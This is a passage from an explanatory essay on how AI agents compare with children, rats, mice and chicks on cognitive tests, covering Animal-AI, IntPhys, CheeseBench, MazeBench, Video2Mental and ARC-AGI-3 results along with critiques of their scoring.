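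Coloured balls stand for food. A green ball adds reward and ends the task, while a yellow ball adds reward and lets the agent carry on. A red ball subtracts reward and ends the task. Bigger balls change the reward by more. Orange patches on the floor reduce reward quickly, and touching a red patch, which players call lava, subtracts a full point and ends the task. Experimenters can add ramps, tunnels, transparent walls, pushable boxes, and U-shaped and L-shaped blocks. They can also switch off the lights, which turns the agent's picture black.

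Psychologists often keep animals hungry so that they will hurry to the food. The arena imitates this by charging the agent for every step:

score = value of food − steps taken / steps allowed

In a task that allows 500 steps, an agent that reaches a green ball worth one point after 200 steps scores 1 − 200/500 = 0.6. If it rolls into lava after 200 steps instead, it scores −1 − 200/500 = −1.4. To pass, the agent has to beat a threshold, which the designers usually set so that it must collect all the food it can get in the time allowed.

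### From open floors to tools

There are 300 tasks in three versions each, which makes 900. The versions differ in details such as where the agent starts or how big the food is. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, a later paper on an updated arena, divide the tasks into ten levels of 90:

| Level | Name | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Food retrieval | Reach food in an open arena |
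| 2 | Preferences | Choose the better reward, or wait for a bigger one |
| 3 | Static obstacles | Get round, over or through things to reach food |
| 4 | Avoidance | Reach food without touching lava or other hazards |
| 5 | Spatial reasoning and support | Infer where food must be from where it isn't, or get food that rests on something else |
| 6 | Generalisation | Repeat earlier kinds of task with the walls, floor or ceiling in new colours |
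| 7 | Internal modelling | Repeat earlier kinds of task while the lights go out from time to time |
| 8 | Object permanence and working memory | Find food that has gone out of sight |
| 9 | Numerosity and advanced preferences | Pick the side with the most food |
| 10 | Causal reasoning | Use blocks as tools to get food |

One of the level 10 tasks is based on the trap tube, a test that psychologists have given to great apes. In the original, the animal has to get food out of a tube without dropping it into a hole in the tube. In the arena, the food is out of reach, with a grey block on either side and lava nearby. The food stays safe if the agent pushes the left-hand block, but ends up in the lava if it pushes the right-hand one.

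To pass, the agent has to recognise the food and the lava in the camera picture, understand that it can move the blocks, and predict where the food will go if it pushes each one. Then it has to drive round to the left-hand block, push it fairly straight, because it has no hands to correct a bad push, and collect the food before time runs out. An agent that doesn't understand cause and effect will usually fail, but so will one that understands the problem and steers badly. An agent that always goes left will choose the correct block, so one pass is weak evidence of understanding unless the agent also passes a mirror-image version of the task.

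People don't always behave sensibly with trap tubes either. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) notes that adults sometimes keep avoiding the trap when it is on top of the tube, where nothing can fall into it.

### The 2019 competition

All the published results on these 900 tasks date from before 2025, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. The first came from the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition in which sixty teams spent four months training agents, according to *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020). The teams had the arena and all its objects and could build any training tasks they liked, but they never saw the tests. When a team submitted an agent, it learned only how many tests the agent had passed.

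Most teams used reinforcement learning. Crosby and colleagues also entered a simple hand-written program for comparison. It adds up the colours on the left and right sides of the picture and steers towards food and away from red. The table gives the percentage of tasks this program passed, the average for the entries that beat it overall, and the percentage for the best entry in each category.

| Type of task | Hand-written program | Average of better entries | Best entry |
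|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 57 | 61 | 76 |
| Y-mazes | 73 | 76 | 88 |
| Detours | 0 | 18 | 31 |
| Radial mazes | 7 | 31 | 52 |
| Inferring where food must be | 0 | 14 | 26 |
| Waiting for a bigger reward | 32 | 29 | 50 |
| Support and gravity | 41 | 31 | 44 |
| Object permanence | 0 | 8 | 26 |
| Numerosity | 41 | 41 | 50 |
| Tool use | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| New colours and surprises | 27 | 35 | 54 |
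| Lights going out | 29 | 41 | 58 |

The entries did best when they could see the food and drive towards it, and worst when the food was hidden or they had to move something else first. Even the best entry solved fewer than a third of the detour tasks, in which the agent has to move away from food to reach it.

Some of the other scores are less impressive when compared with the hand-written program's. The program cannot count, yet it passed 41 percent of the numerosity tasks, the same as the better entries' average. A bigger pile of food fills more of the picture, so steering towards the most yellow is often enough to pass. On tasks involving support and gravity, the better entries did worse than the program. Crosby and colleagues watched them play and found that many failed to recognise food in the top half of the picture, probably because they had trained mostly with food on the floor.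 Scores meant to reflect an understanding of gravity therefore also depended on whether an entry could recognise food high in the picture.

The winning entry, Trrrrr, used a common reinforcement learning method called PPO. Its developer, Denys Makoviichuk, built training tasks by hand, watched what the agent got wrong, and changed the training accordingly. He also gave the agent a small reward for moving upwards so that it would seek out ramps. Crosby and colleagues counted only Trrrrr and the runner-up, ironbar, as relatively general, because their scores varied less between categories than expected from their averages. This is a weak form of generality, since both agents were mediocre across the twelve categories and neither reliably solved every version of a task outside the introductory tests and simple mazes.

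Three entries in the Animal-AI Olympics passed all nine T-mazes, in which the agent cannot see both arms at once. The organisers' website gives a study of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, as its example of an animal experiment for this category.

### Children and a learner from Minecraft

The organisers had assumed people would find the tasks easy. To check, they put 40 tasks online, four from each level, for children aged 6 to 10. Fifty-nine children finished all 40. The analysis excluded seven who had failed at least three of the four easiest tasks, in case their browsers had crashed. It also excluded about half the AI entries, mostly for the same kind of failure. That left 52 children and 30 programs.

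On average, the children earned 61 percent of the available points and the programs earned 34 percent. The two groups did about equally well on the first two levels, but the children did significantly better on the other eight, and also beat the programs Trrrrr and ironbar. At least six children solved each task. Both groups did badly at tool use.

The programs also did much worse at driving to a piece of food when the designers recoloured the walls, floor and ceiling, which should not have mattered. The children were far less affected by such changes, so many of the programs had probably learned what their training arenas looked like as well as how to find food.

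The conditions were not quite equal. Children had twice as long for each task, because they react more slowly and were playing in a web browser. They also watched a two-minute video and could practise as often as they wanted, but this was very little compared with Trrrrr's 70 million training steps. More awkwardly, the children fell into two loose groups related to how much they had played certain kinds of video game, so the test measures some skill at games as well as common sense.

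Voudouris and colleagues later tried Dreamer-v3, a version of the program that learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft. Dreamer has a world model of the kind LeCun asks for. Its training also included one version of every test task, an advantage no competition entry had. The researchers trained it for 25 million steps in total, starting with level 1 and adding one level at a time, then tested it on all 900 tasks. It had already practised a third of these, and the rest were close variants.

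Dreamer would have come only 25th out of 64 in the competition, and a hand-written program would have come 27th. PPO with standard settings, trained on the same tasks as Dreamer, would have come 61st, one place below an agent that acted at random. The winner also used PPO, but in a customised form and with almost three times as many training steps. The choice of training tasks and rewards therefore matters at least as much as the learning method. Dreamer's poor result shows that this particular world model learned slowly, not that world models are useless here. Dreamer did better than chance on only four of the ten levels.

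A simpler experiment in the same paper suggests why. Voudouris and colleagues built a virtual version of the chamber psychologists use to teach rats to press a lever for food. PPO, starting from random places in the arena, never learned to press the button in two million steps. Dreamer learned, and did significantly better when training began right in front of the button and the starting point was moved back in stages. Experimenters train rats in much the same way, as they did with the rats that learned to drive, but a rat needs far fewer than two million tries.

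### Language models at the controls

*A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested three language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on the 40 tasks that the children had played. The models had not been trained for the arena. They received written instructions and a picture, and could use three commands, which let them move a given distance, turn by a given angle, or write down their reasoning. Each model attempted each task three times.

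The models passed some tasks in levels 1 and 2, but after the first levels they passed almost nothing except occasional tasks in levels 5, 6 and 8. None of them did better than the ten best competition entries on any level, and the children did much better overall. Mecattaf and colleagues then added a worked example with pictures, a rough equivalent of the children's video, and tried the first three levels again, but the example made no consistent difference. GPT-4o improved on levels 2 and 3, Gemini got worse on both, and Claude got better on one level and worse on another. With only 12 attempts per level, one extra pass adds 8 percentage points, so most of these changes could easily be due to chance.

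The models had clumsy controls. A model wrote a short script of movements and saw nothing until the script ended, so if it turned right round to look behind it, it could turn past food at its side without seeing it. Momentum also carried the ball further than the script specified. Often a model lined up almost correctly, just missed the food, and had to turn and try again, but it was allowed only 30 scripts per task. The children and the competition entries could adjust their course at every moment. The children could also use what they learned in one task on the next, whereas the models started afresh each time because keeping all 40 tasks in the input would have cost too much.

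Mecattaf and colleagues conclude that the models may lack physical common sense that children have. That may have been true, but the experiment is better evidence that the models steered badly with these commands. A model that cannot reliably reach food in an open arena will fail tests of tool use however much it knows about tools.

Nobody seems to have published a run on the Animal-AI tests with a model from 2025 or 2026, even though the code is public and the models that Mecattaf and colleagues used are several generations old. Current models would probably do better, since they are far better at using pictures and finishing long tasks, but it is unclear how much better. A new run would also need new layouts, because all 900 tasks have been online for years, along with recordings of the competition entries playing them, and could well be in the training data.

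The closest recent evidence comes from other tests. *MetaSpace* (2026) tested the spatial abilities of six agents controlled by models that accept images as well as text. The agents were relatively good at judging size and poor at judging direction. A small comparison group of five people averaged 0.96 out of 1 and did better than all the agents on every kind of task. Poor judgment of direction would also lower an agent's performance in the arena.

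Any new run would also have to address how the model controls the agent. Anthropic pauses its simulator while a language model works out its next move, because many models would otherwise fail by reacting too slowly. The pause lets the test measure a model's best performance, but it removes the time pressure a rat faces when a predator appears.

Anthropic also tests models less directly, for example by letting them write a program to do the steering or train a separate controller by reinforcement learning. A current model allowed to do that in the Animal-AI arena might well produce a better entry than Trrrrr, but its score would mostly measure engineering and would be weak evidence of how the model itself copes with an unfamiliar room.

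### Where would a rat or a bee come?

No rat or bee appears to have taken these tests. Researchers have trained chimpanzees to find hidden fruit in a different virtual world, and the Animal-AI team has suggested giving animals joysticks, touchscreens or a real copy of the arena. A rat would be at a disadvantage in front of a screen because it relies so much on its nose and whiskers. For now, the arena measures how far programs fall short of children, but a program can do much worse than a child and still do as well as a rat.

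A low score on a level also doesn't mean that the player lacks the ability named in its title. Voudouris and colleagues note that children, too, found the object permanence level difficult. Healthy eight-year-olds know that food still exists after it rolls behind a wall, so something else, such as the steering, the time limit or the lava, must have caused many of their failures. The same things presumably caused some of the programs' failures.

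The detour tests are stronger evidence against the 2019 entries, which reached food behind a barrier less than a third of the time. A rat that did this badly would not survive long. Results from radial mazes, which psychologists have used for decades to study memory in rats, are harder to interpret. The best entry passed only about half of these tests, but rats normally practise in a maze, while the entries met each one for the first time and could not change their weights afterwards.

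Bees would probably do very badly on level 10. One of its tasks requires the agent to pull food out of the lava with a U-shaped block. This is much like the string-pulling task, which no untrained bumblebee solved on its first attempt. An agent that fails to use a tool the first time it sees one may be no worse than a bee. The tests measure little of what insects do best, because the designers mostly took them from research on apes, birds and other vertebrates.

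### Spotting the impossible

Competition entries that failed to retrieve hidden food may have lacked object permanence or steered badly. Video tests avoid the steering problem because the program only has to watch. Psychologists use a similar method with babies, who tend to look longer at events that seem impossible, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen.

V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, learns by predicting hidden parts of a video. It predicts a summary of the missing part, as a list of numbers, rather than every pixel. Researchers can measure how far this prediction is from the summary of what really happened, and they call this prediction error "surprise". If the model has learned that objects persist, the error should be larger when a ball vanishes behind a screen than in a matching video where the ball comes out the other side. Guessing which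 of the two videos shows the ball vanishing would be right 50 percent of the time.

High scores on IntPhys, which tests whether a model can pick out physically impossible events, may partly reflect a flaw in the test. *Back to the Features* (2025) reports object permanence scores of 78 and 85 percent for two versions of the original V-JEPA, and 98 percent for Cosmos, a video model from Nvidia. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) later reported that splicing clips together had left traces in the videos, so a model could pick out impossible events without any knowledge of physics. The researchers rebuilt the videos without the traces and left everything else unchanged. One version of V-JEPA 2 scored 70 percent on the original test and 58 percent on the repaired one.

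*IntPhys 2* (2025) describes a harder test, with realistic scenes in which the camera moves and objects pass behind one another in more complicated ways. It covers four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their properties, move along continuous paths, and do not pass through each other. Most of the models tested in 2025 scored at chance, while people were nearly perfect. In the November 2026 study that repaired the older test, every model was still close to chance on IntPhys 2, and the version of V-JEPA 2 that had fallen to 58 percent scored about 53 percent.

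Prediction error might be the wrong measure, since a network can contain information that its prediction error doesn't reflect. Researchers check for this by training a *probe*, a small program that uses the network's internal activity to tell possible from impossible events. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026), a simple probe on the largest V-JEPA 2 was right about 58 percent of the time, although a similar probe could identify which of four visual styles a picture had 98 percent of the time. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) used probes on several kinds of video model, including some that generate video, and the probes scored roughly 55 to 68 percent on IntPhys 2.

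Scores depend heavily on the choice of probe. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), V-JEPA 2 scored 41 percent on IntPhys 2 with the simplest probe and 78 percent with one that could weigh different moments in the video. The better probe scored 18 percent when given only a single frame, so the chance level here must be well below 50 percent, and these figures are not comparable with the others. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found that even on the original IntPhys, results depended on which layers of the network were probed, with the middle layers doing better than the last ones. The networks seem to hold some information about what is physically possible. But a probe learns from labelled examples, so its success doesn't show that the network itself uses this information.

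Extra training has helped a little. *Time-JEPA* (2026) combined video with measurements of physical quantities over time. On another test of impossible events, the original V-JEPA scored 51 percent and the new model 58. A control model trained only on more video reached almost 56, so the measurements added about two points. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) targets the skill more directly, with 150 programs that generate videos of objects being hidden or blocked. Each program produces 10,000 examples that vary in lighting, camera angle and speed. The videos are meant for training as well as testing, so a model trained on them will need a different test to show that it has learned something general about objects.

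LeCun said in Paris that his company's video models can flag impossible events. These results suggest that this is optimistic as a general claim about such models, though AMI Labs may have better ones than researchers have been able to test. The results don't show that the models are less competent than a rat, because nobody has tested rats on IntPhys 2. The object permanence tests that young chicks pass use one or two plain objects and screens. The repaired IntPhys is closer to those tests, and V-JEPA 2 did only slightly better than guessing on it. At least so far, training these models to predict large amounts of video has not reliably given them the grasp of object permanence that chicks show within days of hatching.

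### New worlds

Animal-AI has one small arena, and an agent can learn its colours and proportions. Another way to test for generality is to train an agent in many virtual worlds and then put it in a new one. In 2023 DeepMind showed with its Adaptive Agent that this could work for small, automatically generated games. After training on a huge variety of them, the agent could work out a new game within a few attempts, about as fast as a person, with no change to its weights. Sutton and Javed might not call this learning, but it serves the same purpose as a rat's learning in an unfamiliar maze.

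*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google agent that plays commercial 3D video games. It is built on the language model Gemini, sees the screen as a player would, and follows instructions in ordinary language. The researchers tested it on new tasks in games it had trained on, and in two environments it had not trained on, ASKA (a Viking survival game) and MineDojo (a set of Minecraft tasks). SIMA 2 did significantly better in both than its predecessor, which had struggled there. The researchers think it is approaching the ability of a person playing these games for the first time, but they base this partly on selected examples of play.

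Of the agents discussed here, SIMA 2 comes closest to completing tasks in an unfamiliar place, and an agent that can do this in a complicated game could probably get around a wall to reach a green ball. But Minecraft was less new to SIMA 2 than the word "unseen" suggests, because although SIMA 2 had not trained by playing it, Gemini had almost certainly been trained on thousands of pages about how to play. ASKA is a better test, since people have written far less about it, though it has a lot in common with other survival games. In both games, people also told the agent in words what to do, whereas a rat in a new cellar has to decide that for itself. The agent also didn't have to work out how to walk, because the game character walks forward when the agent presses a key.

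## Can language models solve a laboratory rat's tasks?

Psychologists can't tell a rat its goal in words, as people did with SIMA 2, so they have spent about a century designing tasks that an animal can work out from rewards alone. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) converts nine of these tasks into text and tests thirteen language models on them without telling the models the goals. The best model scored higher than Bugaud's estimate for rodents.

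### Nine tasks and one prompt

Every task starts with the same prompt. It states that the model is in a behavioural experiment, should collect as much reward as possible, and can move forward, turn left, turn right or stay. The prompt also explains the symbols for walls and open floor and gives some general advice, such as repeating whatever brings reward. It leaves out the goal, which the model has to discover by moving around and seeing when the reward changes.

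The table lists each task with Bugaud's estimate of trained rodents' success rate. Only two of the estimates, for the delayed choice and the shuttle box, are for rats, and the other seven are for mice.

| Task | What the animal has to do | Rodent estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Morris water maze | Find a platform hidden under the water of a pool, using landmarks around it | 85% |
| Barnes maze | Find the one hole that leads to an escape, among several that don't | 80% |
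| Star maze | Take the right corridors to a goal | 80% |
| T-maze | Choose the correct one of two arms | 80% |
| Radial arm maze | Collect food from four of eight arms without going back into an arm | 70% |
| Delayed choice | Look at a sample, wait, then pick the option that differs from it | 80% |
| Operant chamber | Press the correct one of two levers for food | 90% |
| Shuttle box | Cross to the other compartment after a signal, before a shock | 70% |
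| Place preference | Spend more time in the chamber where rewards came | 75% |

### The radial arm maze, from wood to text

A radial arm maze has eight arms that run out from a central platform like the spokes of a wheel. In the version that Bugaud copied, four of the arms have food at the far end. The rat runs down an arm, eats any food there, comes back to the middle and picks another. In a perfect trial it finds all four pieces without entering any arm twice. A rat that picked arms at random would manage this about once in 28 trials, so an animal that does it regularly is probably remembering where it has been. But it could instead be smelling its own trail or taking the next arm to the right each time, and experimenters have to watch for both.

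The text version removes the smells. A language model receives an overhead view of the maze as a grid of characters, with hash signs for walls and an arrow for its own position and direction. It replies with a short note to itself and up to eight moves. The program carries out the moves and sends back a new grid and the reward. To visit an arm, the model has to turn the arrow towards it, step to the end, turn round and step back. Going into an emptied arm carries no direct penalty, but it wastes moves, and the trial ends after 400.

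By default the model can see only its last five exchanges, which cover at most 40 moves at eight moves each, so the first arms it visited soon drop out of the record. The model can keep that information in the note, which it can rewrite each time and which holds up to 500 characters, more than enough to list the arms already visited. The text version therefore tests whether a model keeps a useful list and consults it, whereas a rat has no written record to consult.

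Most of the models failed even this task. Bugaud tested six *open-weight* models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, and the best succeeded in 10 percent of trials. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 90 percent, and its successor, Opus 4.7, succeeded in all of them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 never succeeded and mostly chose to stay where it was. The notepad and the short record can't explain why the smaller models failed, because Opus had the same ones. Bugaud reasonably concludes that transformers can do this kind of working memory task and that the weaker models were not good enough at it.

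### The scores

Averaged over all nine tasks, four models came out ahead of the rodent estimate:

| System | Average success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.1% |
| *Rodents (estimate)* | *78.9%* |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best open-weight model | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.6% |
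| Random moves | 38.0% |
| Simple reinforcement learning program | 31.2% |

The reinforcement learning program that ranked last keeps a table of situations and records which move worked in each. It scored 98 percent in the operant chamber and 100 percent in the shuttle box, but failed every trial in the spatial mazes. It did worse overall than choosing moves at random, though it avoided shocks better than every language model.

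The shuttle box produced the oddest result. Most of the leading commercial models scored between 10 and 40 percent, and the best, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 60, while an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scored 95. Since Opus 4.7 cannot have scored above 50 on this task, it must have averaged at least 91 on the other eight. Bugaud suggests that the stronger models were more cautious about acting before they understood the rewards, and ran out of time in a trial of only 50 moves. Another possibility is that the weaker models moved back and forth constantly, so they often crossed before the shock by accident, whether or not they had learned what the signal meant. Counting how often each model crossed when there was no signal would help decide between these explanations.

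Either way, the best model solved a maze that requires careful record-keeping but usually failed to avoid a shock. In Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' terms, its capability on these tasks may be high, but its generality is doubtful.

### Where the rodent figures come from

The rodent figures are estimates from studies of the original tasks, since no mouse or rat took the text version. Those studies usually report how long a mouse took to find the platform, or how many errors it made, rather than a success rate. Bugaud set a pass mark for each task and used the shape of the studies' learning curves to estimate how many trials a trained animal would pass. Bugaud calls the results "order-of-magnitude reference points", which is hard to reconcile with treating a lead of eight percentage points as having matched or exceeded the rodents.

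The rodent scores also depend on the choice of animals. The 70 percent for the shuttle box comes from rats that had been exercising on a treadmill, while sedentary rats in the same study reached only about 53 percent. *CheeseBench*'s page on PyPI, where programmers can download the test, gives the same rodent percentages as the paper, but for five of the nine it cites a different study. Five pairs of studies are unlikely to have led independently to the same numbers, so the figures are probably round estimates of what a trained rodent can do, with a relevant study attached to each.

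The estimates also describe animals at the end of training, which took between four and thirty sessions. The models had no practice beforehand, which makes their scores more impressive. But they had been trained on text about these experiments. Anyone who has read a psychology textbook would think of the radial arm maze on seeing a drawing of eight corridors that meet in the middle and the words "behavioral experiment".

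The water maze has a more basic problem, because its text version shows the platform as a symbol on the grid. A real mouse swims in a pool and cannot see the platform, which is just below the surface. A program that reads the grid and takes the shortest route to the symbol succeeds every time, without learning anything. A language model still has to find out that the symbol is worth reaching, but one lucky visit could be enough. The star maze also has a visible goal. Leaving out these two tasks would not by itself change the ranking, though. Even if Opus 4.7 got 100 percent on both, it would still average 83 percent on the other seven, compared with 78 for the rodents.

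### The best of three scores

The scoring method is a bigger worry. Each model did every task in three views: the map from above, a smaller map centred on the model's position, and a rough first-person view made of shaded blocks. For each task, Bugaud kept only the model's best result from the three. The commercial models generally had ten trials per view, and with so few, the best of three results tends to be high partly by luck.

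Suppose a model's true success rate is 80 percent in every view. In ten trials it will often get seven or nine right instead of eight. Let F(k) be the chance that it gets at most k right in one view. The chance that it gets at most k right in all three views is F(k)³:

| k | One view, F(k) | All three views, F(k)³ |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.893 | 0.711 |
| 8 | 0.624 | 0.243 |
| 7 | 0.322 | 0.033 |
| 6 | 0.121 | 0.002 |
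| 5 or fewer | 0.033 or less | close to 0 |

The expected value of the best result is ten minus the sum of the last column:

10 − (0.711 + 0.243 + 0.033 + 0.002) ≈ 9.0

So a model that succeeds 80 percent of the time will score about 90 percent on average and will get a perfect score nearly three times in ten. The gap between the score and the true success rate depends on that rate. A model at 50 percent would score about 63 percent, while one at 95 percent has little room to rise and would score about 99 percent.

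A bonus of this size could account for all of Opus 4.7's lead over the rodents. Bugaud mentions that counting only the map view lowers the models' scores by roughly 5 to 15 points, which would put Opus 4.7 between 72 and 82 percent, either above or below the rodent estimate. Some of that drop may reflect a real difference in performance, since a model may do better with one view than another. But then it would be fairer to choose the view first and test it afterwards.

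The bonus also exaggerates the difference between the commercial and the open-weight models. The open-weight models typically had about 50 trials per view, so chance inflates their scores less. With that many trials, a true rate of 80 percent would come out at about 85 percent instead of 90.

Opus's perfect score in the radial arm maze does not establish that it is better at the task than a mouse. A model with the rodents' 70 percent success rate would still get ten out of ten in at least one of three views about 8 percent of the time. The gap between Opus and the open-weight models, however, is far too wide to be luck.

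Scores also varied considerably between runs. In side experiments with 15 trials per task, Bugaud tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B under different settings. The default settings served as the baseline for three comparisons and averaged 31.1, 45.9 and 46.7 percent. Changing the settings produced averages from 20 to 57 percent. The model did best when it could see only its last exchange and had to rely on its notes for everything earlier, and it did worse when it wrote out its reasoning. Because the default scores varied so much, any one of these effects could be smaller than it seems. As Bugaud says, the test measures a model together with its interface.

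Stronger models than the ones tested are also now available, and they would probably do better. *CheeseBench* supports the fairly modest claim that by April 2026, the best language models could work out the goals of most of these tasks by themselves and do about as well at the text versions as trained rodents do at the real ones.

### Solving a maze from a picture

A model given a text grid doesn't have to interpret an image. In *CheeseBench*, the two best open-weight models did worse with pictures than with text, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 68 percent to 43 percent. Bugaud attributes the drop to the poor quality of the pictures. *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) examined the same difficulty with cleaner pictures, in a test called MazeBench.

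MazeBench consists of 110 mazes in the style of an old video game, seen from above. The model has to determine whether the treasure can be reached and list the moves in a shortest route. A single wrong move counts as failure. On the 100 ordinary mazes, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 96 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 79. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model in *CheeseBench*, solved only 31.

In their written reasoning, the Claude models first copied the picture into a grid of text, row by row, and then tried routes one step at a time, backing up when they hit a wall. They often copied the picture wrongly. Opus 4.6, for example, turned an 8 by 8 maze into a 10 by 10 one and then searched the wrong maze. When Rodríguez Salgado supplied the correct grid as text, Opus 4.7 went from solving 31 mazes to solving 90, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 6 to 80, so most of their failures came from misreading the picture.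 A high score on a test like *CheeseBench*, which gives the model the grid, is therefore weak evidence that the model could solve a maze it had to look at.

Rodríguez Salgado argues that all the models work this way, including the ones that do well. The evidence for the OpenAI and Google models is indirect, because their full reasoning is not visible. The OpenAI models did badly when they could not reason first (GPT-5.5 went from solving 96 mazes to 15), and they struggled when the mazes got much bigger. When Sonnet was told to trace the path by eye and not to write out a grid, it still wrote one out.

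GPT-5.5 got only four of ten much larger mazes (20 by 20 squares) right. Three of those four had no route to the treasure, so it found a correct route in only one of the seven mazes that had one. It reached its output limit in two others. In three mazes, it gave a route of exactly the right length that was not on the list of accepted answers. That list includes at most 50 routes per maze, so some of these routes may have been correct.

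People also hit dead ends and backtrack when they solve hard mazes on paper, so the models' reliance on search is no reason to dismiss their method. Rodríguez Salgado contrasts this laborious search with people tracing a path through even a large maze in seconds, but the study timed no people. The method's dependence on a complete map matters more here, because a rat never sees its maze from above.

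### Finding the way from a video

A rat has to learn the layout from what it meets along the way, as Tolman's rats did before there was any food to find. *Mind over Space* (Zhu, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives language models a comparable test, called Video2Mental. A model watches a video, usually several minutes long, from a camera that tours a simulated home and stops now and then to look all the way round. The model must then write a map of the main pieces of furniture with their coordinates, and plan a route from one named place to another, landmark by landmark. A simulator follows the plan, which succeeds if the route is passable and ends within a metre of the target.

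Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 5.8 percent of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 3.9 percent. Zhu and colleagues write that the models' accuracy drops steeply over longer distances, but these two models' results don't show this clearly. Sonnet succeeded on 7.9 percent of the shortest routes (up to six metres), 3.6 percent of the middle group and 5.9 percent of the longest (ten metres or more). Gemini hardly varied, with 4.2 percent on the shortest and 3.5 percent on the longest. Both seem to have had trouble with even the simplest routes.

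Sonnet still failed most of the time when the researchers gave it the correct map. It placed the target correctly in 30 percent of cases, up from about 10 percent, but only 13 percent of its routes worked. The researchers take this as conclusive evidence that the models lack spatial reasoning as well as good visual perception. That conclusion is too strong, because the map lists furniture and other objects, but a model may still have to work out from the video which gaps it can walk through.

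An open-weight model did much better after the team trained it on about 21,000 examples of the same kind, succeeding in 38 percent of cases. So a language model can learn a good deal of this skill, but general training had not provided it as of early 2026.

A rat would score zero on Video2Mental because it can't write coordinates. But a rat never has to plan a whole route in advance. If it turns the wrong way out of the kitchen, it can see, smell or feel the mistake and turn back, whereas these models had to plan the whole route from memory without looking again. The test is therefore harder in some ways than a rat's journey home, and a low score doesn't prove that a model steering a robot would get lost. A low score does make it risky to infer from performance in a text maze that a model could learn its way around a house.

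### Games without instructions

*CheeseBench* was meant to test whether a model can discover what to do in an unfamiliar place, but the places it uses are well known. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, avoids this problem by using invented ones. It belongs to the ARC series devised by François Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of allowed actions, but no rules or stated goal. The player has to try things, notice what changes, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to get there.

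The score compares the number of actions a player needs on each level with the number people need when they first see the game. A score of 100 percent means finishing every level in no more actions than the human baseline. The score therefore measures sample efficiency and penalises a program that succeeds only by trying everything.

Models were hopeless at first. On games that ARC Prize keeps unpublished, the best verified score was 0.51 percent in March and 7.78 percent in July. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent in another that preserved more of its earlier reasoning. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the results of 4 December:

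| Model | Standard set-up | With reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The two columns differ in what the model carries from one move to the next. In the standard set-up, it carries only the notes it saves. In the other, the software also keeps the model's reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that no leading model had got past the first level of one game in the standard set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, finished all six levels once the software kept its reasoning.

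The higher scores seem fairer for a comparison with a rat. A rat doesn't forget what it was thinking each time it takes a step, and the added software contains nothing specific to any one game. The higher scores would be less fair if engineers had to write new software for each game, because the engineers would then be doing part of the learning.

These results also bear on the argument between Sutton and his critics about whether a model with fixed weights can learn. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent, built on an open-weight model, that ran offline on a single graphics card and scored 75.56 percent on the competition's public leaderboard. The agent tests each guess about the rules with a few actions at a time, then records in files which guesses it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. It does not train its weights on the games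 it is playing, so whatever it learns about them is in those files and its input text. Its score also suggests that the finding that open-weight models fail in the radial arm maze is out of date.

ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules, with its own shorthand for tracking the state of play, and used them to plan. These rules are a world model in LeCun's sense, since they predict what an action will lead to. But the games are much simpler than a physical environment, because each action has a definite effect on a grid of coloured squares and the player can see the squares without ambiguity.

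ARC Prize designed these games around what people know and can do, and a rat couldn't make sense of them, so they can't show that AI has passed the rat at a rat's own tasks. They do remove one reason to doubt that it could, because the best models can now explore an unfamiliar game, work out its goal and remember what they have learned. But the games pause until the player moves, while a rat in a shuttle box has only a few seconds to act between the signal and the shock.

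## How do artificial agents compare with live mice and chicks in the same setting?

No rodent was tested on the text mazes in *CheeseBench*, so Bugaud could only estimate how well one would do. A few laboratories have avoided this problem by building the same task both for live animals and in a simulator for artificial agents. The animals were mice and newborn chicks, so the results are not direct evidence about insects.

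### Crossing an arena with a predator in it

In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) compared eight mice with reinforcement learning agents in a six-sided arena about two and a half metres across, full of obstacles to hide behind. A thirsty mouse enters through a gate and gets water if it reaches the goal, while a robot hunts it. If the robot can see the mouse, it drives to where it last saw the mouse. If not, it searches a random spot that is out of the robot's sight. When the robot gets within 27.5 centimetres, it catches the mouse and fires a blast of air, which mice dislike.

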